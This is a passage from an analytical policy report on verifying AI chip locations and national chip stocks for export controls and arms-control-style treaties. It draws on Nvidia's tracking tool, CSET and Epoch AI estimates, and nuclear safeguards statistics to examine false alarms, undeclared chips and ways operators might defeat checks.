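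Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence than Foster's recollection. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, but it would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On 30 November 2026 it made the tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (quoted in Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool estimates location from communication delays and server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

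Location checks now seem feasible, but they still cover few chips. Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000, about half a per cent of Epoch AI's worldwide count of 20.2 million. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or explained what happens to operators that refuse. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports that work only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so it does not cover the H100.

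The Act requires a chip to show only that it is outside certain countries, which it can do with an occasional message to a server abroad. Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because it would need vast infrastructure and reliable cooperation between countries. That may be true of following every chip continuously and working out who controls it, but the Act requires less than that.

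Critics also fear that a location feature would become a back door, and compare it with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device from the 1990s that let American police read private communications. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, replies that verifying a location involves no decryption, and that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The point about decryption seems sound, since a signature on a random number reveals nothing about the chip's work. The point about location data fits the 2025 bill better than the committee's version, under which a failure to confirm a location would be enough for a report. Foreign buyers might also distrust American chips that report to an American company, and CSIS asks whether the controls would preserve trust in US technology.

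### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, is the most thorough assessment of location checks so far. They reviewed physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS, network methods and pings. Feldgoise says in the interview with Tavenner that they judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

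Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. Video, for example, is hard to secure because an operator can stage the scene or use AI to generate a false feed, as Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. CSET's researchers recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. The Act would give Commerce more freedom, because Commerce could accept inventory monitoring, which Faisal lists among the options.

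The researchers compared the two methods that passed, pings and inspections, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, they modelled the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This is probably mainly because an inspector has to travel to every site again for each new check, while a server can send another ping for almost nothing.

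Pings outperform inspections in all 10 million simulated cases, but every case shares the researchers' assumptions about smugglers. If smugglers could fake every reply, pings would detect no diverted chips at any price, and inspections would clearly be better. The result therefore holds only if pings catch at least some diverted chips. That assumption is reasonable for criminal rings, but much less so for a government that can extract keys in a laboratory.

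Feldgoise acknowledges that pings have serious limitations and considers inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up. Voltgrid News reports some of the limits second-hand. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Avellar adds that pings reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, when middlemen have them.

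### Why enforcement can live with misses

In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Even a check that caught one diverted chip in ten would therefore be an improvement, if someone acted on the results.

Even a weak location check can be useful, because smugglers ship repeatedly and each shipment is another chance to catch them. Suppose a smuggling ring ships 1,000 chips a month, and each month brings a 2 per cent chance of a lead that ends the operation. The ring will last 50 months on average and ship 50,000 chips. If location checks raise the monthly chance to 10 per cent, it will last ten months on average and ship 10,000 chips. Total smuggling falls by four-fifths, even though nine in ten monthly shipments still escape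 notice. A real ring might avoid detection by changing companies and routes, so the true effect would be smaller.

A larger shipment adds little to the chance of catching a smuggler, because a smuggler who can fake one chip's reply will use the same method on the whole batch. If each of 50 diverted chips has a 10 per cent chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one then stays near 10 per cent. It would be over 99 per cent if each chip's chance of detection were independent.

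Location checks make smuggling harder even if smugglers can beat them, because each chip has its own key that must be extracted separately. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. With checks in force, the people behind that trade would have had to extract the key from every chip or explain why the chips had stopped responding. Avellar argues that a method is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible. Feldgoise also expects some deterrence, but told Tavenner that its exact extent is unknowable.

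### Why false alarms cost more

False alarms take up investigators' time, unlike missed chips, and BIS has few investigators. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects that this would not fully close the gap.

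There seem to be no published error rates for ping checks, and the Act sets none, so the table below uses illustrative rates. It assumes that 100,000 chips are checked, that smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them, and that investigators can follow up 200 alarms, picked at random.

| Detection probability | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Diverted chips confirmed in 200 follow-ups |
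|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 500 | 990 | 67 |
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 95 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 99 | 167 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 99 | 134 |

The check in the last row misses four in five diverted chips, but investigators using it would confirm more cases than with the check in the second row, which misses only one in ten. Lawful chips outnumber diverted ones by 99 to 1, so even a small false alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than true ones. In practice, investigators would do better than these figures because they would start with large clusters of failures and with buyers they already suspected.

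Each alarm also puts a particular customer under suspicion. A company whose chips fail a check may only have changed its network provider, but it could face questions, a delayed licence or a supplier that prefers to sell to someone else. If this happens often, lawful buyers have a reason to choose chips without this risk, and exporters have a reason to resist the checks. Failing to detect smuggled chips also does harm, but it doesn't turn cooperative companies against the system.

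Frequent checks cause more false alarms. If each daily check has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 31 per cent of lawful chips would raise at least one in a year. The server can send many messages and keep the fastest reply, rather than treat a single slow reply as an alarm. Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so this clears a lawful chip on a congested line without letting a distant one pass. The repair time in the Act's reporting rule similarly helps avoid false alarms from longer faults, such as a broken network card.

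Avellar suggests using pings first, and sending inspectors or asking for a video tour only when something looks wrong. BIS could also set generous thresholds where geography allows. For the chip in Singapore, it could ignore any delay below 13 milliseconds and wait for a week of failed checks before contacting the owner, although this would also give a smuggler a week before BIS responded.

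## Counting a country's chips from production, trade and scrapping records

A location check starts from a known chip, so even a perfect check of the invented state's register would show only that the state has at least 1,000,000 chips. The result would be the same whether the state had bought 5,000 chips from smugglers or 500,000. To put an upper limit on the stock, inspectors need evidence from outside the register that shows how many chips factories made, where sellers shipped them and how many their owners destroyed.

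### The chip balance

The method is ordinary stocktaking, and nuclear inspectors use a version of it for uranium and plutonium. The verifier starts with the stock at the beginning of a period, then adds the chips that came in and subtracts those that went out:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips

Inspectors then count the chips that are actually there. The balance difference is the expected stock minus the stock found.

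Suppose the invented state began the year with 700,000 chips. Over the year its factories made 60,000, it imported 280,000 and exported 10,000, and owners scrapped 30,000. The expected stock is 1,000,000. Inspectors find 999,800, so the balance difference is 200. (These figures are illustrative.)

The 5,000 smuggled chips don't affect this result, because they are missing from both the import records and the count. But if smugglers took them from a neighbouring country that never recorded the export, inspectors there will count 5,000 fewer chips than its records imply. A verifier who draws up a balance for every country can therefore find a shortfall in one country that points to hidden chips in another, provided that both admit inspectors. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out, so the expected stock is the opening stock plus production minus scrapping.

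A balance difference of zero doesn't prove that a state is honest. If owners report 3,000 chips as scrapped but hide them, the expected stock and the stock found both fall by 3,000, so the difference is still zero. An operator could also remove 200 H100s and put 200 older chips in their racks, so inspectors have to match models and serial numbers as well as totals. Finding more chips than expected is also a warning, since some must have come from a source that the records leave out. Small differences in either direction can come from ordinary mistakes.

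### The records behind each term

| Term | Main records | How they can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Owners' declarations, past sales | Owners leave chips out, or resellers' customers are unknown |
| Production | Factory output, packaging, memory supply | Factories under-report, or run undeclared machines |
| Imports and exports | Sellers' shipments, customs declarations | Traders mislabel goods, or resell them without a record |
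| Scrapped chips | Destruction certificates | Owners keep chips they reported as destroyed, or discard chips without reporting it |
| Stock found | Inspections, location checks | Operators use decoys or move chips during the count |

Production is probably the easiest term to check, because few companies are involved. A chip factory, or fab, makes the processor on a silicon wafer, and a packaging plant joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging, while only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. A verifier can compare these companies' records. If a chip model needs six memory stacks and the memory makers supplied 600,000 for it, the packaging plant cannot have finished more than 100,000 chips. If the plant reports 80,000, the verifier needs an explanation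 for the other 120,000 stacks. They may be in a warehouse, or in faulty chips that the plant threw away.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes public estimates of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading chip designers use. The component estimates build on Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, so they may not be an independent check on the sales estimates. A treaty body would want the factories' own figures.

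Customs records are less helpful because their product codes cover all processors, memory and computer assemblies. World Trade Atlas warns that these codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. Two countries may also record the same trade differently. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap suggests that one set of records is badly wrong, but a dollar figure doesn't give a number of chips.

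Sellers know how many chips they shipped, but they don't always know where the chips ended up after passing through several middlemen. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. Comparing a company's orders with the chips in its data centres is in effect a chip balance for that company.

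Delays can produce a large difference between the number of chips sold and the number running in data centres, even when nobody has cheated. In the last quarter of 2025 the five largest designers shipped the equivalent of about 4.5 million H100s, according to figures in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If a chip takes a month to get from sale to operation, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents are in lorries, warehouses and unfinished server halls at any one time. A verifier who compared the two totals would count all of these as missing.

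The opening stock is the hardest term to estimate, because it includes chips sold before any treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But an error in that first count would carry over into every later balance. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*), so chips from earlier years, including any that were missed, soon become a small share of the total. The number missed stays the same, however, and a state that hid 50,000 H100s at the start would still have three times as many as it needed for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 180 days.

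### How many chips there are and who owns them

The best public count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, which relies on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips from revenue and average prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's occasional statements about shipments. The database's 90 per cent confidence intervals mostly span a factor of about two, so the interval for an estimate of 1 million chips might run from about 700,000 to 1.4 million. The database leaves out some small designers. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, so it is closer to a record of production since 2022 than to a count of working chips.

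Koopmanschap and Barten took their total of 20.2 million "chips" from Epoch AI, but the unit is almost certainly the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips an inspector would have to find can be quite different. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts as 2 million H100-equivalents.

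The total is also out of date, since it is for the end of 2025. If sales kept growing at the rate that You reports, companies sold about 22 million more H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2026, more than doubling the total.

Epoch AI estimated which companies own the 15.7 million chips without tracking individual chips. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divided the large customers' share among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates and the companies' reported spending. It then added 3 to 6 per cent to their chip counts, because large customers pay less per chip. These estimates give a reasonable idea of how much computing power a company such as Microsoft owns, but they don't identify individual chips or show where they are.

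Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also doesn't give national totals, because it doesn't assign chips to the countries where they are installed. The five American companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but some of their data centres are abroad. A treaty that counted chips by territory would need another source.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents with more work, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. This is a rough judgement, not a calculation. They also use this million as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if the named owners have the chips credited to them. Epoch AI says it assumes nobody diverted chips that Nvidia recorded as sales to its largest customers.

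Estimates are much better when a company publishes more. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024. For 2025 it published only its power capacity, from which Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave had installed about 497,000 chips by the end of the year, or 781,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI checked this using the ratio of computing power to electrical power at another large data centre and got 734,000. A difference of about 6 per cent is very good for outsiders, but it amounts to 47,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times the 16,000 chips in the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP example.

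### Chips made in China

The figures for Chinese-made chips are especially uncertain. Epoch AI bases its estimates for Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, on analysts and press reports. It assumes Huawei sold everything it made, though it acknowledges this may be wrong. Unsold chips would still count towards a treaty limit, but inspectors would have to look for them in warehouses instead of data centres. Epoch AI now also covers Cambricon, another Chinese designer. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on computing systems, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the sector is opaque.

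Estimates of China's share of the world's chips depend on what researchers count. Chinese companies officially owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's newer database of chip imports records the country where chips end up, and puts China's share of the computing power added since 2022 at about 10 per cent, including Chinese-made chips. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may explain part of the gap. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the import data, puts China's share at about 18 per cent by number of chips. This share is higher because China relies more on slower chips. China's share would therefore count as nearly twice as large under a treaty that limited the number of chips as under one that limited computing capacity.

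The import estimates work because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips cross at least one border on the way to a data centre. Chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese data centres do not cross a border, so Epoch AI has to add an estimate of domestic production, and an inspector would need access to the factories.

### Checking the accounts from factory to destruction

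*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) works out how inspectors might get this access, mainly with methods that states have already accepted for nuclear weapons and materials. States would give every AI chip a unique identifier and report its type and location to an international organisation. They would also report chip-making machines. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites or destruction plants, or in transit between them for a limited time. A large stock of chips anywhere else would be a violation, whatever the owner used them for.

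Instruments on the fab's machines would record how much they produced, and inspectors would monitor everything that left the site. The inspectors would also compare the fab's purchases of materials with its reported output and look for undeclared machines and secret rooms. Cameras and GPS trackers would guard against theft in transit, and an inspection soon after delivery could reveal that some chips had never arrived.

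At data centres, inspectors would choose identifiers at random from the register and ask to see the chips. They would also count the chips in the server rooms and check whether the identifiers on some of them were in the register. Only this second check can reveal undeclared chips. Baker would also have inspectors watch the exits in case staff moved chips from room to room ahead of them. Sites might have to keep each chip for a minimum period, so that an operator could not always claim that a requested chip had just left.

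Inspectors would watch the destruction of old chips to make sure nobody carried them off. Alternatively, states could store old chips until they were obsolete and then destroy them. Obsolete chips may still be a concern, since better algorithms can make an old chip more useful for a given purpose.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against undeclared chips and tentatively considers the scheme highly reliable. Nobody has tried it, and Baker presents it as a demonstration that such checks are possible, not as a policy proposal. The case for it relies on the record of similar methods in nuclear arms control, which have worked much better at declared sites than at secret ones. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. States built secret facilities instead, and the early safeguards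 system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect them.

Baker lists four states in which the IAEA investigated facilities that turned out to be undeclared. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the UN Security Council had given it exceptional powers after the Gulf War. A state that wanted to hide AI chips would probably also keep them away from its declared sites.

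### Tracking chips or searching for data centres

Verifiers can try to keep chips from reaching secret sites, or they can search for the sites. MIRI's draft treaty relies mainly on tracking chips. States would keep clusters in monitored facilities, monitor new chips from production onwards, and halt production at any fab where such monitoring was impossible. The main argument for this approach is that chips are much harder to make in secret than to hide. Only a few companies can produce them, but a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

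Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well satellites could find data centres of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must shed about 10 megawatts of heat, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. An image classifier that they cite detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

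Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw large, steady loads just as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to run about 100 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could conceivably visit all the sites above 10 megawatts, but not all those above 0.1 megawatts. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents may escape detection if a state actively conceals it.

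Tracking chips works better than searching for hidden sites as violations get smaller, because inspectors follow each chip individually. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search would fail first. But tracking new chips doesn't find those that went missing before the treaty, and a search can find a site even if every record about its chips is false. Satellites can also search without the state's permission. These are strong reasons to search as well as track, and the nuclear cases support doing both.

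The balance helps inspectors decide what to search for. If it leaves 5,000 H100s unexplained, those chips would need only about 5 megawatts, and satellites might well miss them even at a single site. If it leaves 50,000 unexplained, satellites would probably find them at one site, but not if they were split among 50 sites of 1,000 each. Inspectors would then have to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, or go back to the records and try to account for more of the chips.

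### How uncounted chips weaken a 90 per cent cut

Uncounted chips matter most when a treaty requires deep cuts. Suppose that each party must destroy 90 per cent of its chips, and that one of them has never declared 5 per cent of its stock. It destroys 90 per cent of the chips it declared, which leaves 9.5 per cent of its original stock, and it still has the undeclared 5 per cent. It therefore keeps 14.5 per cent, or about 15 per cent, instead of 10. If c is the required cut and h is the hidden share of the original stock, both written as fractions, then:

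share kept = (1 − c) × (1 − h) + h

| Required cut | Share an honest state keeps | Share kept with 5% hidden | Hidden chips as a share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 84% |

After a 50 per cent cut, the cheating state has slightly more chips than an honest state that started with the same stock. After a 90 per cent cut it has 45 per cent more, and after a 99 per cent cut it has about six times as many.

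If the invented state's 1,000,000 declared chips were only 95 per cent of its stock, it would also have about 52,600 undeclared chips. After a 90 per cent cut in declared chips, inspectors could watch the remaining 100,000 but would not know about the other 52,600. At 40 per cent utilisation, the hidden chips could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in 55 days.

A first count might realistically miss 5 per cent of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents are about 5 per cent of the world total they use, although law-abiding owners would declare theirs under a treaty. To keep hidden chips below a tenth of what remains after a 90 per cent cut, inspectors could miss no more than about 1.1 per cent of the original stock. Public estimates have margins of error of tens of per cent, which is far too wide. Factory and shipment records might be accurate enough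 if the parties opened them to inspectors. Until they do, it would be safer to make the cuts in stages and leave the deepest until inspectors have established the size of the original stock.

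## How errors on single chips add up in a total

In the invented state, a check that raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of lawful chips would raise about 10,000 false alarms among 1,000,000 chips. Export officers could follow up only the most suspicious alarms. A treaty verifier looking for a diversion of 16,000 chips can't ignore the rest, because they could include much of a real violation or be mistaken for one. But the verifier can still estimate the total accurately, even if many results for single chips are wrong and it doesn't know which ones, provided that the errors are unrelated and it knows how common they are.

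### Independent and shared errors

Two errors are independent if one makes the other neither more nor less likely. A loose cable on one chip, for example, has nothing to do with a broken network card on another. If each of n lawful chips independently raises a false alarm with probability f, the average number of alarms is n × f. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is:

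√(n × f × (1 − f))

If each of 1,000,000 chips has a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm in a check, the average is 10,000 alarms and the standard deviation is about 100. About 95 checks in 100 would produce between 9,800 and 10,200 alarms, because server rooms with more alarms than average tend to offset those with fewer. With a hundred times as many chips, the standard deviation would be only ten times as large.

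A shared error affects many chips at once, so it doesn't cancel out. Suppose the verifier uses one server for each of 40 facilities to ping all 25,000 chips there, and each server has a 1 per cent chance of being much farther away than the verifier's records show. If a server is farther away, all the chips it pings will seem to reply too late. The average is still 10,000 false alarms, but the standard deviation is now about 15,700. About two checks in three would produce no false alarms, and the others would produce 25,000 or more.

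Even a slight correlation between errors can greatly increase the standard deviation of a large total. If ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two chips, the standard deviation is √(n × f × (1 − f) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)). For the invented state, a correlation of 0.0001 raises the standard deviation from 100 to 1,000. In a trial on 500 chips, the same correlation would raise it by only about 2.5 per cent, so the verifier would probably not notice the correlation.

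Missed chips can also have a common cause. A chip designer might use one master key to sign the separate keys of all its chips. Anyone who stole the master key could sign keys for fake chips, and a room full of small devices could then respond to checks in place of an entire facility's chips. Clerical errors can be just as large. If a clerk enters a delivery of 25,000 chips twice, the records include 25,000 chips that never existed, and the balance difference is larger than the violation size even though nobody has taken any chips.

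Nuclear inspectors have long separated random errors from systematic ones. IAEA (1982), a statistics manual for inspectors, also covers short-term systematic errors, such as those that last until someone recalibrates an instrument. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, model a measurement as the true value multiplied by 1 + S + R. The systematic error S is the same for every item measured under one calibration, while the random error R is new each time. If both are typically 1 per cent and an inspector adds up 100 equal items measured under one calibration, the random part shrinks to 0.1 per cent of the total, but the systematic part is still 1 per cent.

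The reprocessing plant at Tokai in Japan, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, shows how much such errors can change a total. In January 2003 government scientists said that the plant should have extracted 206 kilograms more plutonium since 1977 than it had. By April the government had reduced the gap to 59 kilograms and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the government's explanation for the other 147 kilograms: 106 had gone into liquid waste, 29 had decayed into americium and 12 were stuck in the fuel's metal casings. An estimate that ignores decay is too high for every batch, so the gap grows with each batch added. The IAEA was confident that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News'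 *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. But the 147-kilogram correction was equal to 18 significant quantities, and Lyman questions how the government could have calculated such precise figures.

### The 3.3 standard deviation rule

A verifier needs a rule for deciding when a balance difference is too large to be due to chance. Bonner and colleagues derive the one that nuclear inspectors commonly use. The difference combines many small errors, so it roughly follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of σ. If nothing is missing, it averages zero, and inspectors who raise an alarm above 1.65σ will wrongly suspect an honest operator in 5 per cent of tests.

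If an amount L is missing, the difference averages L instead of zero. For it to exceed the alarm level 95 per cent of the time, L must be another 1.65σ above that level. The smallest loss that inspectors can detect with these probabilities is therefore:

L = 1.65σ + 1.65σ = 3.3σ

Inspectors would catch a loss of 1.65σ only half the time. Lyman argues that they should accept more false alarms to improve the chance of detection, given the harm a stolen bomb's worth of plutonium could do. But reducing σ has much more effect, because even a 10 per cent false alarm rate would lower the smallest detectable loss only to 2.9σ.

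In the invented state, a verifier who knows that exactly 1 per cent of lawful chips raise false alarms can expect 10,000 alarms with a σ of about 100, and could detect an excess of about 330. If the verifier knows the rate only to within 0.2 percentage points (one standard deviation), any error in it applies to all 1,000,000 chips, which adds an uncertainty of 2,000 alarms. Combined with the chance variation, this gives a σ of √(100<sup>2</sup> + 2,000<sup>2</sup>), or about 2,002, so the excess must reach about 6,600 to be detectable.

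| Illustrative false alarm rate | Uncertainty in the rate (percentage points) | Expected false alarms | σ | Smallest detectable excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 10,000 | 100 | 330 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 10,000 | 2,002 | 6,600 |
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 5,000 | 2,001 | 6,600 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 50,000 | 296 | 980 |

Halving the false alarm rate barely changes the smallest excess a check can reveal if the uncertainty in that rate stays the same. The check in the last row raises five times as many false alarms as the one in the second row, but it can reveal an excess about one-seventh the size. For a total, knowing the error rate accurately can matter more than lowering it. A lower rate still helps, because someone has to investigate the alarms and because a very low rate limits how uncertain it can be.

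A verifier could measure the error rate by testing chips that inspectors have just seen in place. About 2,500 chips would be enough for an uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points if the errors were independent. The trial has to be run under real conditions, since Bonner and colleagues warn that errors predicted from an instrument's design can be smaller than those found when an operator and an inspector measure the same items. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report that the lack of reliable figures for the operator's measurement errors was a major problem at Tokai.

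Comparing two checks of the same chips can help when the false-alarm rate is poorly known. If the rate is the same both times, the uncertainty about it cancels and only chance variation remains. The smallest detectable increase would then be about 460 alarms instead of 6,600. However, chips already missing at the first check affect both counts, so the comparison can reveal only new losses.

### Correcting for a known error rate

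Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Their standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive and explain. Applied to chips, let m be the share of chips that are out of place, d the detection probability, f the false alarm rate and q the share of checks that raise an alarm. Alarms come from chips that are out of place and from lawful ones, so:

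q = d × m + f × (1 − m)

Solving for m gives the correction:

m = (q − f) / (d − f)

Suppose 12,000 of the 1,000,000 chips raise alarms, the detection probability is 90 per cent and the false alarm rate is 1 per cent. The estimate of m is then 1,000,000 × 0.002 / 0.89, or about 2,250 chips. If the verifier knows both rates exactly, the standard deviation of this estimate is about 120 chips. If the false alarm rate is uncertain by 0.2 percentage points, the standard deviation is about 2,250 chips, as large as the estimate.

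Edwards and colleagues' own example has the same weakness. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 per cent) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. After correction, the estimate fell to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty about false positives, because the study that measured their rate included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If that result had been negative, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7 per cent.

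The correction doesn't work when d equals f, because the check is then equally likely to flag lawful and diverted chips, so its results can't be used to estimate how many are missing. When the two rates are close, small errors in either cause large errors in m. Both rates must also hold for the chips that the verifier checks. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes this condition as having unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy for the given application.

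Accuracy can vary a great deal with the mix of cases. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault alarms in industrial machinery, puts human reviewers' false positive rate at 5 to 10 per cent for groups of recordings that were easy to judge and 58 per cent for the hardest cases. The study therefore corrects each group separately. A chip verifier could do the same for each facility, chip model or type of network connection.

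The correction can also give a negative number if there are fewer alarms than the false alarm rate alone would produce. The machinery study replaces negative results with zero. A treaty verifier should treat a clearly negative result as a warning that at least one assumed rate is wrong.

### When an operator chooses the errors

*From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of disease surveillance, notes that the estimator is unbiased in large samples "under constant test characteristics". A cheating operator has good reason to change those characteristics and can do so in at least two ways.

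An operator can lower the detection probability for diverted chips by replacing them with devices that answer every ping correctly. If it replaces 50,000 chips this way, the other 950,000 raise about 9,500 false alarms. A verifier who still assumes a detection probability of 90 per cent would estimate that minus 560 chips are missing. The estimate falls further as the operator replaces more chips.

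The other way is to change the false alarm rate after the verifier has measured it. Suppose the operator neglects the network during the trial, so that 1 per cent of lawful chips raise alarms, then repairs it and halves the rate. The operator can now remove 5,600 chips without faking any replies. About 5,040 of the removed chips raise alarms, and the remaining chips raise another 4,970. The total is close to the 10,000 that the verifier expects, so the corrected estimate of missing chips is close to zero. Comparing this check with an earlier one wouldn't help, since the number of alarms has hardly changed.

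More chips would not solve either problem, because the operator has chosen errors that all favour concealment. Inspectors can make such manipulation harder by repeating trials without notice and choosing the chips themselves. They should also base the assumed detection probability on attempts to defeat the check, since a trial on cooperative operators' chips measures only how the check performs when nobody is cheating. A second method that fails for different reasons also helps. For example, an operator who can fool a server with a stolen signing key would still need the right chips in the rack when an inspector arrives to read their serial numbers.

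### Why large totals are harder to check

When σ is a fixed percentage of a total, the smallest detectable loss grows with the total, even though the number of chips needed for a violation stays the same. Koopmanschap and Barten use a worldwide total of about 20 million chips. If a verifier knew this total to within 1 per cent (one standard deviation), σ would be 200,000 and the smallest detectable loss about 660,000 chips, which is 41 times the 16,000 chips in the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP example. To detect a loss of 16,000, the verifier would need to know the world total to within about 0.024 per cent.

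The invented state's small total makes the task easier, but a 1 per cent error is still too large. With that error, the smallest reliably detectable loss would be 33,000 chips, and the verifier would have slightly less than an even chance of noticing a diversion of 16,000.

Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at the reprocessing plant in Rokkasho, northern Japan, which is designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Lyman reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 1990 that, with a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent and one full inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss would be 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. The standard deviation would be about 75 kilograms, or nine significant quantities. To detect the loss of one significant quantity, inspectors would have to reduce the standard deviation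 to 2.4 kilograms, about 0.03 per cent of a year's plutonium.

Better instruments have not closed this gap. In 2001 the IAEA still expected an uncertainty of 1 per cent for a reprocessing plant, according to Lyman. Bonner and colleagues, most of whom worked at the IAEA, acknowledge that large plants cannot get σ low enough to meet the detection goal. Their example is a plant that handles 100 significant quantities a year. Even with an error of 0.5 per cent, inspectors there would have only about a 64 per cent chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity.

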